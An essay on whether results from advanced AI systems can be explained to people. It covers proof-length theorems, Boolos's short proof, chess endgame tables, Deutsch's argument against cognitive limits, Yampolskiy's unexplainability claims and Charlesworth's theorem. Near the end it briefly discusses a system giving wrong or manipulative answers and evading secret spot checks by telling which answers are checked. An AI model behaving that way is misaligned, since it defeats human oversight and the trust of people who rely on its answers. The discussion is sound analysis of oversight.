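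A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* considers the similar case of a person who thinks with a pencil, and argues that any understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. Einstein's notes helped him understand because the important points ended up in his head, where he could reason with them further. By this standard, a group's work would give people understanding only if the main points eventually came together in one person's mind.

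A long proof may also be shortened later. Calude and Staiger (2022) note in *Long and short proofs* that first proofs tend to be unnecessarily long. Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Niels Abel later proved this in nine pages.

But page counts can mislead. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege's 1893 warning that a proof can look short only because its author has skipped steps. Each of Abel's pages may take much longer to read than one of Ruffini's.

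### Information that has no shorter description

A counting argument shows that some information can't be shortened. There are eight strings of three binary digits (0s and 1s), but only seven shorter strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each shorter string describes at most one of the eight, at least one has no shorter description.

The argument also limits how many strings can be shortened a lot. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. The number of strings at least ten digits shorter is:

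1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1

This is less than 1/512 of 2ⁿ, so fewer than one string in 500 has a description that saves ten or more digits, whatever language the descriptions use.

Some medical results might be impossible to explain to a person. Suppose that whether a drug works depends on 20 gene variants, each of which a patient either has or lacks. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If each variant adds a fixed amount to the drug's effect, 20 numbers are enough to explain every case. If the effect follows no pattern across the combinations, the only complete explanation is a table with more than a million rows.

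However, the results people care about are rarely random strings, and proofs never are. Calude and Staiger point out that a program searching through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. If the program tries shorter proofs first, the phrase "the first proof of this theorem that the search finds" describes a proof in one line, however many pages the proof fills.

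That description is no use to a reader, who would have to run the search to see the proof. A short description is therefore different from a short explanation. Yampolskiy quotes earlier researchers who likewise noted that the standard measure of a string's shortest description reflects how much information the string contains, but not how hard it is to understand.

### Short theorems with long proofs

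Results about proof length are more relevant here. Calude and Staiger show that no computable formula can use a theorem's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. This applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that covers enough arithmetic.

Suppose such a formula gave a limit of a million symbols for the shortest proof of some statement. A computer could check every possible proof up to that length, and if none worked, the statement would have no proof. The same procedure could determine whether any given statement was provable, which Gödel and Turing's work shows is impossible.

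Calude and Staiger also give a specific example about Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers: "This statement has no proof in PA that contains fewer than N symbols." Here N is greater than 10⁸⁰, a rough estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe.

1. If the statement had a proof with fewer than N symbols, it would be false. Peano arithmetic could confirm that the proof existed, and so would contradict itself.
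2. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. This is what the statement claims, so it is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every string of fewer than N symbols. But the universe doesn't have enough particles to write that proof down.

Steps 1 and 2 prove the statement in only a few lines because they assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. Without that assumption, the proof would be impossibly long.

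In 1936, Kurt Gödel announced a general theorem about this effect, now called the speed-up theorem. It concerns a series of systems in which the lowest describes whole numbers, the next also describes sets of whole numbers, and so on. For any computable function f, such as multiplying by a billion, some theorem has a proof of n steps in one system but needs more than f(n) steps in the system below. Gödel never published a proof, and Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

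*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes an example by the logician George Boolos of how a new concept can shorten a proof. The premises are that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D, where f is a function that grows extremely fast. f(3, 5) is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

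The obvious proof goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). In logical systems that don't allow helpful intermediate statements, even the shortest proof has roughly f(5, 5) steps, so nobody could write it down.

Boolos also gave a short proof, in a logic that allows statements about all properties. It defines a collection of the numbers that have every property that is true of 1 and, whenever it is true of a number, is also true of the next. It then shows that applying f to numbers in this collection always gives another number in the collection. So f(5, 5) is in the collection and must have D. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reports that Benzmüller and Brown verified this short proof with two computer proof assistants.

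*Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, quotes a warning that mathematicians may be wrong to assume, as they often have, that short, interesting theorems have short proofs. A reply titled *length of proofs* gives a more natural kind of example than those above, finite versions of Kruskal's theorem, which concerns sequences of branching diagrams. These versions are short to state, but all their proofs in some standard systems are extremely long.

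The first post also expresses the hope that stronger axioms about infinite sets will give "short neat proofs" where people now have only clumsy ones. A listener would have to learn the new axioms, just as they would new definitions, and would also need a reason to accept them.

None of these theorems shows that a particular AI result lacks a short explanation. A system may fail to find a shorter one because it lacks the right concept. In Boolos's example, a person found the concept that shortens the proof.

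### Chess wins with no known plan

Chess endgames are a more concrete case. Programs have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, kings included. They started from every possible checkmate and worked backwards, marking the positions one move from checkmate, then two moves, and so on. In some positions, the quickest forced win takes more than 500 moves.

Strong players can follow each move but see no plan behind most of them. The only complete explanation anyone has is the table of positions, which shows that every alternative to the chosen move draws, loses or takes longer to win. The method that produced the table is easy to explain, but knowing it doesn't help a player find the next move.

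Even a short win in chess can take a long time to explain in full. Yampolskiy suggests that a program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. There is only one line of play to follow if the opponent has a single legal reply each time, but there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, if the opponent has three replies at each of 11 turns.

The long endgames may follow some principle that nobody has discovered. They are also unusual because a computer can check every position. It can't check every possible drug or proof of a hard theorem, so a system that succeeds at those problems must use some pattern to narrow the search. That pattern could be the basis of an explanation, though it may be spread across billions of numbers in a network.

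### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. The forum discussion of universal explainers quotes the main passage, and Deutsch expanded on it in the interview with Patel. The argument has four steps:

1. Brains are universal computers. With enough time and memory, they can run any program that any other computer can run.
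2. The only limits on a brain's hardware are therefore speed and memory. People can extend both, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
3. If another mind had special hardware for some kind of insight, that hardware would also be a computer. People could build a device to do the same job.
4. If something remained beyond people even with such aids, it would have no explanation at all. Deutsch considers belief in such things an appeal to the supernatural.

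The argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A commenter in the forum discussion says that with unlimited time and paper they could probably calculate a number like the huge one in Boolos's example, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. Another replies that Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining. If so, the fact that brains are universal computers isn't enough to show that they can understand every explanation.

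A second objection is that real brains have limited memory and speed. Another commenter argues that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, because it limits which theories a person can consider. Deutsch told Joe Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that an ordinary computer also has finite memory but still behaves like a universal one on tasks within its limits.

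Notes can make up for limited memory, but using them takes more time. Suppose an idea requires comparing every pair among 1,000 items. At ten seconds each, the 499,500 comparisons would take almost 1,400 hours. By the end, a person might have complete notes but no overall picture of what they show.

Deutsch would reply that people could improve their brains as well as their notebooks. A commenter accepts this but adds that the improved person might not be able to explain the idea to their earlier self. Deutsch's claim is about what people could become able to understand, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that someone could explain every result to a particular listener as they are now.

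Patel's third objection is that people differ. In a national survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and people at that level may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asks whether all of them could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch replies that they could, apart from people with brain defects, although they might first have to learn a whole culture of logic and science. Deutsch thinks most differences between people are in their "software", which they can change.

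Patel counters that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that adults may treat both twins alike because of some unidentified trait. This reply makes his theory hard to test, because an unknown influence or a lack of motivation could account for any failure to learn. Patel's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because test scores measure how well people do in a limited time, not what they could learn with unlimited time and good teaching.

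### The case for concepts beyond human minds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. John Horgan defends this view in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, arguing that people evolved through natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He adds that most physicists accept quantum mechanics because its predictions work, not because it makes sense to them.

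The point about evolution shows only that human understanding might have limits. Natural selection didn't design people to do calculus either, yet many can do it. Quantum mechanics is a mixed example, because physicists can apply it to new cases but disagree about what it implies about the world. Deutsch finds that it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, but Horgan says this interpretation convinces very few other physicists.

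Deutsch replies that chimpanzees have the right hardware but lack the right program. He guesses that someone could, in principle, install a human intellect in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, Rees's comparison shows the limits of minds below a threshold that humans have already crossed. But Deutsch does not prove that there is no further threshold above the human one.

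The philosopher Colin McGinn offered a more precise version of Rees's idea in 1989. A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. McGinn's example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness by looking inward and the brain through their senses. Neither method shows them both, and McGinn thought that neither could provide the concept that links the two.

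McGinn's view also answers Deutsch's charge that such limits are supernatural. McGinn believed that the link between brain and consciousness is natural and has an explanation, but one that human minds can't form. However, scientists often form concepts of things that nobody perceives or finds by looking inward. They developed the concept of an electromagnetic field, for example, because it explained their observations. People might also lack a theory of consciousness only because they are still missing some prerequisites.

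History gives some reason to think missing prerequisites are the more common problem. A baby born in 1600 had much the same brain as one born today, but no adult in 1600 could have followed an explanation of a nuclear reactor in an afternoon. The necessary concepts took centuries to develop, though students now learn them in a few years. So if nobody can follow a result today, that is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

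This evidence is one-sided, though, because today's textbooks contain only concepts that people managed to learn. As one of the forum commenters puts it, all people can do is "notice confusion". When a concept confuses them, they can't tell from the confusion alone whether they lack prerequisites, a short explanation or the ability to form the concept.

### How far Yampolskiy's arguments go

Yampolskiy claims to have shown that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain accurately and understandably. The paper defines two kinds of impossibility:

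- **Unexplainability:** for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

Yampolskiy supports the first claim by comparing explanation with compression. A network may base a decision on billions of numbers, so an explanation must either leave some out or become as unwieldy as the network. Yampolskiy then cites the counting argument, which shows that some strings can't be shortened without losing information. But the argument doesn't show that any actual decision is one of those strings. The comparison also concerns the computation behind a decision, and a person can understand a proof without knowing how a network found it.

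Whether a result can be explained depends largely on how accurate the explanation must be. If it must be completely accurate, nobody could explain why a kettle boils, since a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules and each has its own path. People explain boiling by temperature and pressure, which leaves out the individual paths but still answers the question.

Yampolskiy also uses a weaker standard that requires an explanation to keep all the information relevant to the decision. Suppose a system scores a loan applicant on 100 facts and approves anyone who scores more than 50. Twelve facts give this applicant 70 points, and the other 88 facts could together take away at most 15. The applicant would score at least 55, so the twelve facts fully explain the approval. If the other facts could take away 30 points, the score might fall to 40, and the twelve facts would not be an adequate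 explanation.

A system could also limit itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions. That is a real drawback, but it shows that people may have to choose between performance and explanation, not that explanation is impossible.

The arguments for incomprehensibility are weaker. One is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with far more. That limit would prevent a person from holding a complete copy of the larger mind, but people can understand things without copying them. For example, a child can understand that there is no largest whole number without listing every number.

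In another argument, Yampolskiy suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 250 would indicate how rare someone's performance is, not which concepts they could understand. On the usual scale, that score is ten standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach if scores followed a bell curve.

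Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, treating decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as their proofs. Some true statements have no proof in a given system, so on this view some decisions have no explanation. But if an AI system has proved a statement, a proof exists, and if it hasn't, the AI system lacks that explanation too. Yampolskiy concedes that turning a decision into a statement doesn't necessarily preserve its meaning. If the meaning changes, the decision could have an explanation even if the statement has no proof.

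Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable". The short proof that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2 is a counterexample, because it is complete and a school student can follow it. His more modest point, that superhuman systems will probably produce some explanations too long or complex for people, is plausible but remains a prediction.

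### Charlesworth's limit on self-knowledge

Yampolskiy also cites Arthur Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, a mathematical result with a narrower subject. It concerns halting problems, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Roughly, the theorem is that if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how well a program solves halting problems, the agent can also deduce that the program can't solve every halting problem that the agent can.

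Charlesworth gives an informal version of the reasoning. Suppose S is a program that tries to say whether other programs halt. Someone writes a new program, CheckMate, that asks S about CheckMate itself and does the opposite of what S predicts:

- If S answers that CheckMate halts, CheckMate runs for ever.
- If S answers that CheckMate does not halt, CheckMate halts.
- If S never answers, CheckMate waits for ever.

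S therefore gives either a wrong answer or none. Anyone who knows S well enough to tell which will happen can give the right answer about CheckMate, which S can't do.

Now suppose that S is a perfect simulation of the person studying it. S would then have all of that person's abilities, so the person can't know S this well. Charlesworth turns this reasoning into a theorem by replacing "person" and "know" with precise definitions. The "person" in the theorem can be a human, a machine or a group, and it can make mistakes about other programs as long as it is right about S.

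The theorem is about what an agent can deduce, and Charlesworth leaves the word "understand" out of it. The conclusion that no agent can fully understand itself also depends on what Charlesworth calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. On this view, fully understanding something in the physical world requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is right.

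In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) uses a related theorem to argue that either human thinking is not computation or people have a "blind spot" about their own thinking, or both. The argument also applies to any finite group of people, and to their understanding of an AI system that accurately simulates them. Charlesworth doesn't use Gödel's theorem, because that would require people never to contradict themselves in their reasoning.

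Both theorems limit understanding of oneself, or of a perfect simulation of oneself, so neither implies that people can't understand what a more capable system produces. Yampolskiy suggests that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself, and this may be true of a complete account of its own workings. But mathematicians explain theorems without knowing how their own brains work, and an AI system could likewise explain its results without understanding its own workings.

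### What people can do without understanding

People may still be able to verify a result that nobody can understand. A second program can recompute the table of chess endgames, and Lean can check a proof of any practical length. Gödel foresaw part of this in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces. He imagined a machine that could quickly tell whether a statement had a proof of a given length. Such a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

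Most medical results have no proof to check, but people can test them. Suppose a system recommends epilepsy drugs from a table with a million rows. If its advice failed in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 straight successes are good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

This evidence covers only patients like those in the test. It can't show whether the advice is safe for people who take a new medicine, but the pharmacologist could predict that from the enzymes.

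When people can neither verify nor test a result, they have to decide whether to trust its source. Yampolskiy warns that people who get used to accepting unexplained answers wouldn't notice if a system started giving wrong or manipulative ones. Secret checks can reduce this risk. Suppose people check one answer in 20, and the system starts getting 10% of its answers wrong. After 200 answers they will have made ten checks, with a 65% chance of finding at least one error. After 1,000 answers the chance is above 99%.

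Such checks are possible only for questions that people can answer in some other way. Trusting the system's other answers means assuming that it is just as reliable when nobody can check, which is hard to establish if the system might be able to tell which answers people can check.

People already trust many explanations they can't follow, usually because somebody else can. The epilepsy patient may never learn about liver enzymes but can rely on a doctor, who can ask a pharmacologist, who can measure the drug in the patient's blood. A listener can't rely on experts in this way when no human understands the result.
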